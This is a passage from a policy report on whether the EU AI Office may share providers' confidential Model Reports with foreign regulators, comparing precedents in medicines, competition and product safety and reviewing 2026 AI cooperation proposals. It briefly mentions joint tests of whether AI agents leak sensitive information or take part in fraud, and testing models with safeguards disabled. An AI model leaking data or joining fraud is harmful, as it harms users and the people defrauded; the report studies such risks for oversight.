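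The FDA certified the EU bodies and exchanged new commitments with them in August 2017, five years after the law changed and 14 years after the first arrangements. RAPS's *EMA and FDA to begin sharing* explains that the FDA still had to sign a similar commitment with each member state before that state's inspectorate could receive the reports directly.

A related agreement, under which the EU and the US rely on each other's factory inspections, also took time. The FDA needed five years to assess the regulators of all 28 member states, finishing with Slovakia in July 2019, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*. A foreign AI regulator might be just as wary of sending secrets to the AI Office if it could pass them to 27 governments.

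The promises on both sides have limits. In its 2010 commitment, published in FDA's *EMA Europe*, EMA promised not to disclose American information without permission, subject to the EU courts. By 2017, when the information was about to include trade secrets, the EU side was more guarded. It certified to the FDA that it could protect the information only as far as the exceptions in the EU's access-to-documents law allowed, and promised to rely on those exceptions in good faith.

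US law exempts certain drug information received from foreign governments from freedom of information requests, but only for a period set in the written agreement, or 36 months if the agreement sets none. The FDA's 2017 commitment sets no period, so the 36-month limit applies. Ordinary trade secret protection continues after that, but the statute does not let officials withhold anything from Congress or defy a court order. If Congress or a court demands the information, the FDA can only promise to tell the EU and try to keep the information from the public.

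All of this rests on texts that the parties did not intend to be legally binding. A Commission director-general signed the 2017 commitment, and neither side's text mentions approval by the Council of the EU. This was a year after the Commission lost the court case about its addendum with Switzerland, so the Commission evidently still thought administrative arrangements were possible. But the Council may have approved the text without a public record.

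The American side cites the regulation and statute that permit it to share, while the EU side is described only as "authorized", with no law named. Article 78(5) would give the AI Office a clearer legal basis but also a stricter condition, because its arrangement must guarantee adequate confidentiality.

EMA has kept adding partners. EMA's *International arrangements* records that the agency renamed its confidentiality arrangements "working arrangements" in June 2026 and added New Zealand's health ministry to the list in July. The Korean example may be the most useful for AI. EMA's *Confidentiality arrangement with MFDS of Republic of Korea* describes an arrangement of April 2024 that grew out of a temporary one for COVID-19 medicines. Similarly, a serious AI incident that affected two countries could justify a narrow, temporary arrangement, which would give the two regulators some experience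 of working together before they discussed a permanent one.

### Competition

Under the EU's 1991 competition agreement with the United States, the authorities can exchange confidential information only if the company that supplied it waives its protection. Clifford Chance's *European Commission and Japan Fair Trade Commission agree to update their cooperation* (2016) notes the same restriction in the EU's agreements with Canada and Korea, and in its agreement with Japan at the time. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion of an Agreement* (2012) calls this restriction the "major deficiency" of such agreements, especially in cartel investigations.

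Cartels are the problem because a company suspected of fixing prices has no reason to sign a waiver, unless it has already confessed in return for lenient treatment. Companies that want to merge do have a reason, since they benefit if EU and US regulators reach consistent decisions quickly. AI providers would probably behave similarly. They might let two regulators exchange information before a release, but not after an incident for which either could fine them.

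The EU's agreement with Switzerland was the first to go further. It allows the two competition authorities to discuss any information they need for their cooperation, including evidence from investigations. They may also send each other documents without the company's consent, but only if both are investigating the same or related conduct. The requesting authority must ask in writing, describe its case and identify the companies involved as far as it can. The other authority decides which documents are relevant and may refuse.

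The recipient can use the documents only for the purpose stated in its request, and never to punish individuals. It must oppose outsiders' requests to see them and keep even the existence of its own request secret. If a company confessed to a cartel in return for leniency or agreed to settle, what it disclosed in that process cannot be sent abroad without its written consent. The negotiators presumably feared that companies would otherwise stop confessing.

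The AI Office could learn from that rule, because it also depends on what companies volunteer, as OpenAI and Anthropic did after the July break-ins. A provider that expected its account to reach foreign regulators might report the next incident later or in less detail. An AI arrangement could give voluntary disclosures the same protection, while still letting regulators exchange answers to formal requests.

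The Commission's reasons for trusting Switzerland also help interpret the word "adequate" in Article 78(5). The Commission found Swiss confidentiality rules "comparable" to the EU's and concluded that business secrets would therefore have an adequate level of protection. It also observed that the two authorities had similar investigative powers, applied similar rules and recognised similar rights for companies. A provider's lawyers could cite this reasoning, although it is not a legal definition, if the Commission later proposes an AI arrangement with a country whose rules are much weaker.

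The agreement took about eight years to go from exploratory talks to entry into force. Martenet (2017), in *Switzerland's Competition Law Relationship with the EU*, dates the talks to 2006 and 2007. The Council authorised negotiations in December 2010 (Council of the European Union, *Council Decision of 22 April 2013 on the signing of an Agreement*, 2013). The two sides signed the agreement in May 2013, and it took effect in December 2014.

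Part of the difficulty was constitutional. The Commission had proposed to conclude the agreement under the EU's trade powers, but the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 October 2014 on the conclusion of an Agreement* (2014) relies on the treaty article for competition rules and on Article 352, a reserve power that requires a unanimous Council vote. A binding agreement on AI secrets could raise a similar dispute over which treaty powers apply.

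The authorities made little use of the new power at first. Martenet, then president of the Swiss competition authority, reported in July 2017 that they had not yet transmitted any documents. But when both were reviewing the same merger, they no longer needed a waiver to discuss the substance of the case, and they often discussed it to avoid contradictory decisions.

Swiss law also requires the Swiss authority to notify a company and invite its views before sending its data abroad, but the company cannot appeal. Under EU law, the *AKZO* and *SEP* judgments suggest that a provider could demand a reasoned decision that it can challenge in court.

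Other attempts have been slow too. In October 2008, the European Commission obtained a mandate to add the exchange of evidence to the agreement with Canada. Almost eight years later, there was still only a proposal to conclude the new text, according to the European Parliament's *EU/Canada Agreement* (2016).

In February 2026 the EU signed a competition agreement with Britain, whose rules are still close to its own. Under the agreement, each side's domestic law determines whether companies must consent to the sharing of their information (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland*, 2026). Unlike the Swiss agreement, it does not itself provide a way to share information without consent. EUbusiness (2026) reports that consent will remain necessary, and White & Case's *Bridging the Channel* expects that companies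 will often still have to sign waivers. The agreement was not yet in force in April.

The agreement's rules on onward disclosure are worth copying. A British official who receives EU information may not pass it to another British authority without the sending authority's written approval, and may never pass it to a foreign body that does not enforce competition law. These duties continue after the agreement ends. In an AI arrangement, a similar clause would stop a regulator from giving a Model Report to its country's intelligence service, or to an AI security institute, unless the Commission agreed.

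### Medical devices and dangerous products

The EU's medical device law has the wording closest to Article 78(5). Article 109 of Regulation 2017/745 lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" with which they have confidentiality arrangements. Unlike Article 78(5), it does not require the exchange to be necessary, the protection to be adequate or the transfer to comply with trade agreements. The AI Act's wording seems to be based on a formula like this one, with those conditions added.

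This may explain why Article 78(5) fits AI security institutes so badly. Nearly all the bodies that oversee medical devices are regulators, so the phrase "regulatory authorities" would have excluded almost no one that device officials wanted to talk to.

Article 109 does not mention the company's consent or limit what the recipient may do with the information. The arrangement would have to set those terms, but no arrangement made specifically under the clause appears to be public. Device regulators do exchange safety reports through an international forum that includes the EU.

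Political disputes can limit information sharing even between close neighbours. In May 2021, during a dispute over its wider relationship with Switzerland, the EU did not update the medical device chapter of their mutual recognition agreement, and the Swiss regulator lost much of its access to the European system for monitoring devices. Swiss secrecy law was presumably no weaker than when the Commission found it comparable for competition cases.

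The EU runs a rapid alert system, now called Safety Gate, through which national authorities warn one another about dangerous consumer goods, such as toys that could choke a child. The General Product Safety Directive of 2001 allowed other countries to join by agreement if access was reciprocal and the agreement included confidentiality rules corresponding to the EU's own. The regulation that replaced it in December 2024 also requires reciprocity. It allows occasional exchanges in justified cases, but systematic exchanges need an administrative arrangement.

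China has received alerts about Chinese-made products since 2006, under a memorandum of understanding. Its authorities can use them to find the manufacturer and stop exports. Canada gained access through the trade agreement it signed with the EU in October 2016, followed by an administrative arrangement with its health ministry in November 2018. The EU and Canada exchange selected information about dangerous products and the measures they have taken in response.

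Much of an alert is public, including the product's name, its photograph and the danger it poses. The non-public part may name suppliers or include test reports, but it would rarely help a rival improve its own products. The EU could therefore work with China on product alerts long before it could have considered sending China a pharmaceutical company's trade secrets. A warning does not require the manufacturer's consent, because a company could otherwise delay news of its own dangerous product.

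An AI warning could follow the same pattern. If a model were helping people attack water systems, the Commission could tell other governments which model was involved, what it was doing and which version had been corrected. It could leave out the prompts that bypassed the model's safeguards and the company's explanation of why those safeguards failed.

### Online platforms

In 2024 the Commission services that enforce the Digital Services Act signed administrative arrangements with Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, and with Australia's eSafety Commissioner. Both arrangements provide for discussions between technical experts, joint training and research on subjects such as protecting children and the effects of algorithms.

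These arrangements do not let EU officials share platforms' secrets. Article 84 of the Digital Services Act binds officials to professional secrecy, and the Act has no clause like Article 78(5) of the AI Act that lets them share confidential information with a third country. A non-binding arrangement could not remove this legal duty. British law lets Ofcom disclose information to overseas regulators that ministers have listed, so the obstacle is mainly on the EU's side.

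The Commission signed both arrangements within two years of the law's adoption, much faster than the Swiss agreement, presumably because so little was at stake for the companies. Officials can still learn a lot from such contact. An Ofcom expert can explain how to test an age check without revealing what any one platform said about its own. Similarly, AI regulators could compare methods for testing models without exchanging results. They would have to be careful with examples, since describing "one large provider" may well identify it.

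### What carries over to AI models

That last problem arises because so few companies make the most capable models. EMA and the FDA deal with many manufacturers, so removing a name from a document can sometimes hide its source. A description of a frontier model's size, training method and test results would identify the provider to any informed reader. But the small number of providers also makes it practical to ask for waivers. The Commission could ask each signatory of the Code which parts of a Model Report it would allow a particular regulator to see.

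Waivers would not be enough by themselves. A provider under investigation could refuse to give one, as cartel members do. Even if the provider agreed, sharing the pathogen test might not be safe for the public.

The Swiss condition that both authorities be investigating the same conduct would also work well for AI model information. It helps define when sharing is necessary under Article 78(5), and it would have suited the July break-ins if another country's regulator had also been investigating them. But it would not allow regulators to exchange reports routinely, as medicines regulators do, because most Model Reports do not concern a suspected infringement.

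Medicines regulators can justify routinely sharing information because they assess the same drugs for much the same purpose. Each can also obtain most of the information itself, and American law explicitly makes this a condition for sharing inspection reports. But few foreign governments can compel an AI company to provide anything like a Model Report. A regulator without that power would receive information it could not have demanded, and would have little of comparable value to send back. If the Commission applied the American condition to AI, it could share only with countries whose laws were about as demanding as the AI Act.

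The national-security value of the information is a greater obstacle. In its commitment, the FDA recognises that drug files may contain national security information, but this is presumably unusual. It could be normal in a Model Report, because military planners could learn what the model can do in a cyberattack from the same test results that interest a safety regulator. Once foreign officials had read the results, a promise to use them only for "civil regulatory purposes" would be difficult to check. The Commission could instead discuss the most sensitive passages with a few foreign experts without sending the text, as the Swiss and EU competition authorities do with their evidence.

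Leaks of AI model information are also harder to repair than leaks in other fields. The Swiss and British competition agreements require the recipient to report an accidental disclosure and discuss how to limit the harm, which may be enough when a price list reaches the wrong lawyer. A drug company whose inspection report leaks may still have patents, but an AI company often relies on secrecy alone to protect a training technique. A method for defeating a model's safeguards could also spread within hours. An AI arrangement would therefore need stronger precautions before the transfer, such as a log of every reader and a security check of the recipient, similar to the FDA's certification.

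The medicines route has a more realistic timescale, since developers could release and replace several generations of AI models during a negotiation as long as the Swiss one. The Commission and a trusted regulator could start by sharing warnings and testing methods, then add selected confidential material once each had seen how the other handled the earlier information.

| Field and partner | Legal basis | What may go abroad | Company's consent | Limits on use | Time taken |
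|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines: United States | Non-binding commitments; US statute for trade secrets | Most regulatory information; full US inspection reports since 2017 | Needed to publish, not generally to exchange | Civil regulatory use for trade secrets from inspections | 14 years from first arrangements to full reports |
| Competition: United States | 1991 agreement | Confidential information only with a waiver | Required | Terms of the waiver | Signed in 1991, but needed later Council approval |
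| Competition: Switzerland | Binding agreement | Evidence about the same or related conduct | Not always required | Purpose of the request; no penalties for individuals | About eight years |
| Medical devices | Article 109, Regulation 2017/745 | Confidential information under an arrangement | Not mentioned | None in the clause | No arrangement under the clause appears to be public |
| Consumer products: Canada and China | EU product safety law; trade agreement with Canada; memorandum with China | Information about dangerous products | Not required for warnings | Set by each arrangement | Canada: two years after the trade agreement; China: in place since 2006 |
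| Online platforms: Britain and Australia | Non-binding administrative arrangements | Expertise and research, not platforms' secrets | Does not arise | Professional secrecy still applies | Within two years of the law's adoption |

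## Has the EU made any agreement that would carry confidential AI information?

The EU has agreed to cooperate on AI with several foreign governments, but its arrangement with Singapore and its work with foreign AI institutes do not appear to meet the conditions in Article 78(5). Most of the new international bodies that several governments proposed in 2026 could not receive the AI Office's confidential information without a change in EU law.

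### A mandate to cooperate

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) created the AI Office about five months before the AI Act's adoption. Article 7 of the decision gives the Office the international tasks of promoting the EU's approach to trustworthy AI, contributing to cooperation on AI regulation and governance, and helping to implement international agreements on AI rules. The Office may work with international organisations as well as third countries, whereas Article 78(5) of the Act covers only third countries' regulators.

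Under the decision, the Office contributes to work that others lead. It must coordinate with member states and follow EU positions, and the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, keeps its role in foreign and security policy. Article 66 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also allows the AI Board, where the member states sit, to contribute to cooperation with foreign authorities and international organisations and to advise the Commission on international matters.

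None of this permits anyone to disclose a company's secrets. The 2024 decision expressly mentions only one exchange of information, between national authorities, in a passage about applying the Act inside the EU. The Commission could revise the decision to give the Office a broader mandate, but a Commission decision cannot override an act of the Parliament and the Council.

Officials from the Office can explain to their Japanese counterparts how it assesses a Framework and discuss published tests with them. But the mandate alone does not allow them to disclose what a provider found in the pathogen test. The Commission would first have to satisfy Article 78(5).

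### Singapore

The Commission signed an administrative arrangement on AI safety with Singapore in November 2024. *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (MDDI, 2024), an announcement by Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, names the AI Office and its parent department, DG CONNECT, as the European participants. The Singaporean participants are the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the Digital Trust Centre, a university centre that serves as the country's AI safety institute.

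The participants agreed to exchange information and best practices, test general-purpose AI models together, and develop tools and benchmarks. They also planned joint research, work on technical standards and discussions of new trends. These activities cover much of what the AI Office does.

That assumption is probably wrong. The announcement mentions no promise to keep information secret, and it says experts may share information with universities, think tanks, businesses and other government agencies. That suits a paper on how to test a chatbot in several languages, but no provider would want its development plans shared that widely.

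The choice of recipients is another difficulty. The Digital Trust Centre is a research body, so it is unlikely to count as a regulatory authority. The Infocomm Media Development Authority is more likely to qualify because it regulates telecoms and media. But the Commission would still need to explain why such a regulator needed a Model Report, and a general wish to advance AI safety would hardly be enough.

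Roberto Viola, the director-general of DG CONNECT, signed for the Commission. The FDA's commitments on medicines show that officials at this level can agree to share secrets, at least if nobody objects. But the announcement does not mention Council approval, and an administrative arrangement is normally not binding, so any guarantee of confidentiality would depend heavily on Singaporean law.

When the two sides signed, Article 78 did not yet apply and the Code of Practice did not exist, so they could not have drafted terms for Model Reports. The arrangement may contain a confidentiality clause that the announcement left out, or the two sides may have added one since. Even with such a clause, they would still need to identify a suitable recipient.

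Joint testing is less straightforward, because Article 78 protects what officials learn in carrying out their tasks, including test results. If the Office and the Singaporean institute ran the same test on a model that any customer can use, the provider could hardly claim the model's answers as its own secret, although the two bodies might have to protect them for reasons of public security. If the Office instead used its powers under Article 92 to examine the weights or remove the safeguards, its results would clearly be confidential, and a general agreement to test models together would not allow the Office to send them to Singapore.

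### The network of institutes

The EU and Singapore also belong to a network of government bodies that study advanced AI. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but by November 2026 it was called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the name used in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The new name omits "safety" and describes a scientific body rather than a group of regulators.

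Its members first tested models together in San Francisco in November 2024. They ran a second exercise in Paris in February 2025 and published the results of a third that July, to coincide with a meeting in Vancouver. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the third exercise, which concerned AI agents (programs that plan, use tools and carry out tasks by themselves).

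One strand of the exercise examined whether agents leaked sensitive information or took part in fraud, and the other examined cybersecurity. The AI Office and two other members ran the agent evaluations for the cybersecurity strand. The participants pooled their technical and linguistic expertise, and were at least as interested in how to test agents as in how any particular agent performed. Their most useful lesson was that small changes in a test's design can significantly change its results.

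The Commission's announcement does not name the models or mention confidential material from their providers. The testers may not have needed any. To test an agent, an evaluator needs a model, a set of tasks and a record of what the agent did, and an ordinary customer can get access to the model.

The Office also had little to share when the announcement appeared on 17 July 2025. Chapter V and Article 78 began to apply about two weeks later, so the Office could not have used documents obtained under the Act. Providers might still have given the testers special access voluntarily.

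A future exercise could easily be different, because testers often need the provider's help to measure what a model can do without its safeguards, and the results may themselves be dangerous. The members would then need rules on who could see those results. In theory, the whole network could sign one agreement, but members without regulatory powers would still have trouble qualifying as recipients of confidential information.

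### Britain, Japan and other partners

The EU has broader cooperation frameworks with several other countries. It agreed digital partnerships with Japan and South Korea in 2022 and with Canada in 2023. It set up a Trade and Technology Council with the United States in 2021 and another with India in 2023, and it has a trade and cooperation agreement with Britain. These frameworks cover AI among many other subjects, and governments created them mainly to coordinate policy and trade.

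These frameworks are unlikely to guarantee secrecy for Model Reports. But a framework of this kind can lead to a more specific text, such as a memorandum or an exchange of letters between two agencies, which could contain confidentiality terms. The EU may therefore already have a suitable arrangement with at least one of these six countries.

For comparison, Britain and Norway published the full text of a recent AI agreement. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed on 12 November, provides for closer cooperation between Britain's AI Security Institute and AI Norway. The two bodies will share best practices on security, testing and evaluation, and exchange knowledge about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The text has no confidentiality clause and states that it "does not create rights or obligations under international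 or domestic law".

If the AI Office had signed the same text, the text would not satisfy Article 78(5), because a statement that creates no obligations cannot guarantee confidentiality. The ministers also plan closer work between a British defence taskforce and Norway's defence centre for data and AI. That is not improper, but a provider would want to know that one part of the partnership could not pass a safety report to the other.

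Once the AI Act becomes part of the EEA Agreement, Norwegian authorities may receive some model information from the AI Office. They could not rely on the statement to pass it to Britain, because the ministers left each country's obligations under other international agreements intact, and Norway's obligations would by then include Article 78.

No published arrangement has been shown to meet Article 78(5). There could be unpublished ones, because Article 78(5) does not require the Commission or a member state to publish an arrangement or announce an exchange. Any of the 27 member states could also have made its own arrangement.

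Complete secrecy would be hard to maintain for long, because the Commission would probably have to involve the Council, and so all the member states. A provider notified of a transfer might also object publicly. A national authority might face less scrutiny than the Commission.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

During 2026 the debate moved from arrangements between agencies to new international institutions. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, is signed by leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also signed. The Finnish and Norwegian leaders are listed first, and others can still sign.

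The signatories want companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask members of the United Nations (UN) to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI models cross certain capability thresholds.

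Incident sharing would require the least legal change. The Commission can already warn other governments without revealing anything confidential. To send a provider's root-cause analysis, it would need an arrangement that meets Article 78(5) and a regulator to receive the analysis. The AI Act would not have to change if every recipient qualified.

The proposed institution would need more, although the signatories do not specify what information it would receive. To decide that a model had crossed a threshold, its staff would need test results at least as detailed as those in a Model Report. The Framework would be the most useful document for calling a meeting before that happened, because it contains the provider's forecast of when its models will reach the next risk tier. Verification would also require evidence beyond the company's own account, such as records of computing power or direct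 access to the model.

Article 78(5) covers only regulators in third countries, so it would not allow the Commission to give any of this confidential material to an international institution. The Parliament and the Council could amend the paragraph to include international organisations, or the EU could conclude a treaty, which would bind its institutions and take priority over ordinary legislation such as the AI Act. The Council would have to approve the treaty, and the Parliament would probably have to consent. The treaty could not override the duty of professional secrecy in the EU's founding treaties, so it would still have to protect the documents.

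Von der Leyen's signature commits the Commission politically to exploring the idea, but it is not a confidentiality arrangement and does not authorise the AI Office to prepare a transfer.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada has a related proposal for an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the board on 22 September with his counterparts in the G7, a group of large advanced economies. The prime minister, Mark Carney, had suggested a body similar to the Financial Stability Board, in which finance ministries, central banks and regulators monitor risks to the world's financial system.

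Canada does not appear to have published a design, and its own role is a little unclear. The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026) reports that Solomon pointed to domestic legislation when reporters asked whether Canada was leading the effort. He described one Canadian contribution as "very leading", a $150 million investment in work on safer AI by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who also helped write the Code of Practice. Karadeglija's *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026) reports that by 3 December Solomon was telling reporters that governments needed to set something up very quickly.

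Article 78(5) would not be enough if the board evaluated models before release. Signatories of the Code need not deliver a Model Report before the model goes on the market, so the AI Office might have nothing to send when the board began its work. Providers would have to give the board access themselves, either voluntarily or under new laws in the countries where they develop their models. To impose that duty, the EU would also have to deal with the AI Act's exemption for research and development before release.

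A body closer to Carney's model could operate without most of this. The Financial Stability Board cannot bind its members and depends on what they choose to contribute. Claims Journal (2026) reported in April that the Board was gathering information from its members about the risks of Anthropic's Mythos model, so that regulators and central bankers could judge the danger of autonomous cyberattacks. The EU was still waiting for access to Mythos at that point. The financial officials could start because they were pooling their own knowledge of the risks, which they could do without holding Anthropic's files.

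An AI board could work in the same way. The AI Office would read a Model Report in Brussels and tell the other members, in general terms, that a new model had made a certain kind of attack easier. If the Office removed everything confidential, EU law would not need to change. But the other members would have to trust the Office's judgement, because they could not see the evidence.

### The G7, the G20 and the UN

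The Commission is also seeking a wider agreement. Uuk, summarising a Financial Times article, reports that Virkkunen is pursuing global AI rules through the G7, the UN and the G20, which includes China. The EU renewed its efforts in November, after the Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress, hoping that a weakened Donald Trump would find an agreement harder to resist. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance, but would take time.

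Of the three, the G7 would be the easiest place to share secrets, since it has few members and most already cooperate closely on security, but its progress has been modest. At a private lunch with Trump and other leaders in June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set AI rules, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, but nothing binding came of it. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* mentions a scheme for "trusted partners". The phrase is promising, but a confidentiality arrangement would have to specify what the partners could see and what would happen if one of them broke confidentiality.

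At the UN, almost any government could take part, which would make it much harder to protect a company's files. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General wants countries to act within a year, which is very little time to negotiate a treaty on sharing trade secrets. Even with only two parties, the competition agreement between the EU and Switzerland took about four years to enter into force after the Council authorised negotiations.

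Nine governments and nine companies signed a less ambitious declaration in Paris on 9 November. The signatories included Britain, Japan, Canada, France, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the Commission or the US government. They agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them.

They also recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents and early warning signs, and agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. Finland, France and the Netherlands also signed, but the declaration does not exempt their authorities from Article 78 if they hold model information from the AI Office.

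| Proposal | Recipient | Information | Change in EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared incident reports | Governments and regional organisations | Facts of serious incidents, perhaps with causes | None for warnings; an Article 78(5) arrangement for confidential details |
| International institution | A new body, perhaps linked to the UN | Not specified; probably test results and evidence for verification | Amendment or treaty for confidential information |
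| Technology Stability Board | A board of governments or regulators | Access to models before release | Amendment or treaty for confidential information from the Office; new duties for providers if access is compulsory |
| Paris repository | The public | Non-sensitive evaluation findings | None |
| EU efforts in the G7, G20 and UN | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | Depends on the agreement |

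### Should the EU share more?

Incidents are the best reason for wider sharing. Virkkunen has warned that events such as the Hugging Face break-in are often international and likely to recur. In such a case, one country's regulator may hear from the company that built the model, another from the victim and a third from the firm that hosted the servers. If they cannot compare these accounts, each may miss facts the others have. The AI Office and a foreign regulator could need each other's information equally.

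An AI agent can do a great deal of damage over a weekend, which is too little time to negotiate a confidentiality arrangement. The Commission would have to prepare one in advance, with a named recipient and terms limited to incidents, even if it saw no immediate use for it.

Supporters of sharing also argue that it would reduce duplicated work, but this argument is weaker than it looks. Several governments may pay experts to design similar tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and a company may have to answer the same questions many times. However, the 2025 joint exercise found that small differences in test design can change the results, so a second team's test partly checks the first. Governments could also save much of the cost by sharing their testing methods, which usually belong to the testers, not the companies.

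Reassurance is harder to assess. Many of the countries whose leaders signed the Finnish and Norwegian call have no large AI company and little capacity to test models, yet their citizens use the same products. The signatories want every region to have access to trusted evaluation. If the AI Office told a government only that a model's risks were acceptable, the government might reasonably ask how the Office knew. A visit to Brussels by one of the government's experts, or a report from an evaluator both sides trusted, might satisfy it and would reveal less than the full documents.

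But every additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. An institution open to all UN members might have to satisfy more than 190 governments with very different secrecy laws and intelligence services. A leaked description of the pathogen test could help someone anywhere in the world, and the EU could not undo the damage by expelling the government responsible.

Wider sharing could also make companies less candid. This matters more in AI than in some other fields because the Office still has limited means of checking what companies report. The civil society groups and researchers who complained about these limits in their open letter also urged the EU to support Canada's board. The two positions are in some tension, because a company that expected the board to receive its Model Report could comply fully with the Code and still describe its doubts more blandly.

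There is no direct evidence yet of how AI companies would react to such sharing. Drug companies still submit their files to regulators who share them, but they cannot sell a medicine without approval, and AI providers need no comparable licence from the Office. The information most at risk of being withheld is probably what providers volunteer. The companies signed the Paris declaration, which suggests that they accept some sharing about incidents but is not evidence that they would accept the circulation of their research plans.

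American opposition is the largest practical obstacle to a global body. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that the United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI as 20 countries called for stronger oversight in September. Many of the most capable models come from American companies. A board without the United States could study them after release, but it would struggle to see them before then unless the companies cooperated against their government's wishes. The new Congress may be more sympathetic, but it cannot negotiate an agreement in the president's place.

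The same opposition is less of a barrier to an arrangement between the EU and one other country. Britain and Japan do not need American permission to promise the Commission that they will keep information confidential. Before sending an American company's test results to another government, the Commission would still have to consider how the US government might react, and whether the information it received in return was worth the risk of a dispute.

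## Can foreign governments get the same information without the AI Office?

The AI Act does not stop a provider from showing its Model Report to any government. Article 78 binds the officials who receive a report. It also binds anyone else "involved in the application" of the Act, which could be read to include providers, but it covers only information obtained in carrying out tasks under the Act. A provider does not obtain its own test results that way.

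It is less clear whether a provider may share what the Commission sends it. A list of questions about a security incident shows what the Commission suspects, and the Commission could argue that a company endangered an investigation by passing the list on. That argument would be hard to win, because answering a regulator's questions is not obviously a "task" under the Act.

Other laws and contracts may restrict what the provider can share. The samples in a Model Report could contain users' personal data, which EU law protects, and an outside evaluator's contract may limit who can read its findings. None of these restrictions is a general ban, so what a foreign government can learn depends mostly on what the company will volunteer and what the government can compel it to disclose.

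### Testing agreements

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models directly, and leading developers have voluntarily given it access before release, as Stan notes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). This access can go well beyond what a customer gets. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tests of three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The institute ran them on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses, and both Astra models solved it.

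A government that can run such a test may not need the provider's account of the provider's own test. In the pathogen example, British testers could repeat the experiment and would know exactly how they had scored it, which is more than the AI Office knows from reading a Model Report. But they might not learn why the company considered the risk acceptable, how it trained the model or what it planned to build over the next six months.

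Other governments learn less from British testing. In an early policy document, the institute, then named the AI Safety Institute, said it aimed to publish only some of its results and would restrict proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It also has no legal power to require access. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that when the White House asked American developers in September to hold back new models, the institute had to wait until the request was dropped.

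The American equivalent, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 for access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It was then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, gives its current name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The latest change presumably follows the executive order of 29 September that replaced the term "artificial intelligence", described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

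In May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI remained in place in updated form. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none.

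The results are also shared more widely than they would be in Brussels. Evaluators from across the US government may take part, a task force of national security experts gives regular feedback, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. An American intelligence analyst could therefore learn the result of a test like the pathogen one as the agreements normally operate, whereas the AI Office would need a legal basis to tell any foreign official.

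A second American route began in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It provides for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to the models with the strongest cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage, uses a classified threshold to decide which models qualify. The order calls for confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements and rules out compulsory licensing.

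It is unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for having no public criteria for that status. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had finalised the framework in August without publishing it. A month later, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

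CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader. It has also stopped publishing its research, so the US government learns from its tests but everyone else now learns little.

### What Britain can pass to Canada

Governments can also learn about a model from each other. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (13 October 2026) builds on a May 2024 agreement between the two countries' institutes. They plan regular exchanges on frontier models' capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. Sensitive reporting may go through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

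That last provision makes the partnership a more promising route for model information than the EU's arrangement with Singapore, which has no announced channel for secrets. But the announcement does not say that either institute will hand over a company's documents, and the two sides are only "exploring" coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. Britain's agreement with each developer would probably determine whether a particular result could go to Ottawa, and no public record shows that one has.

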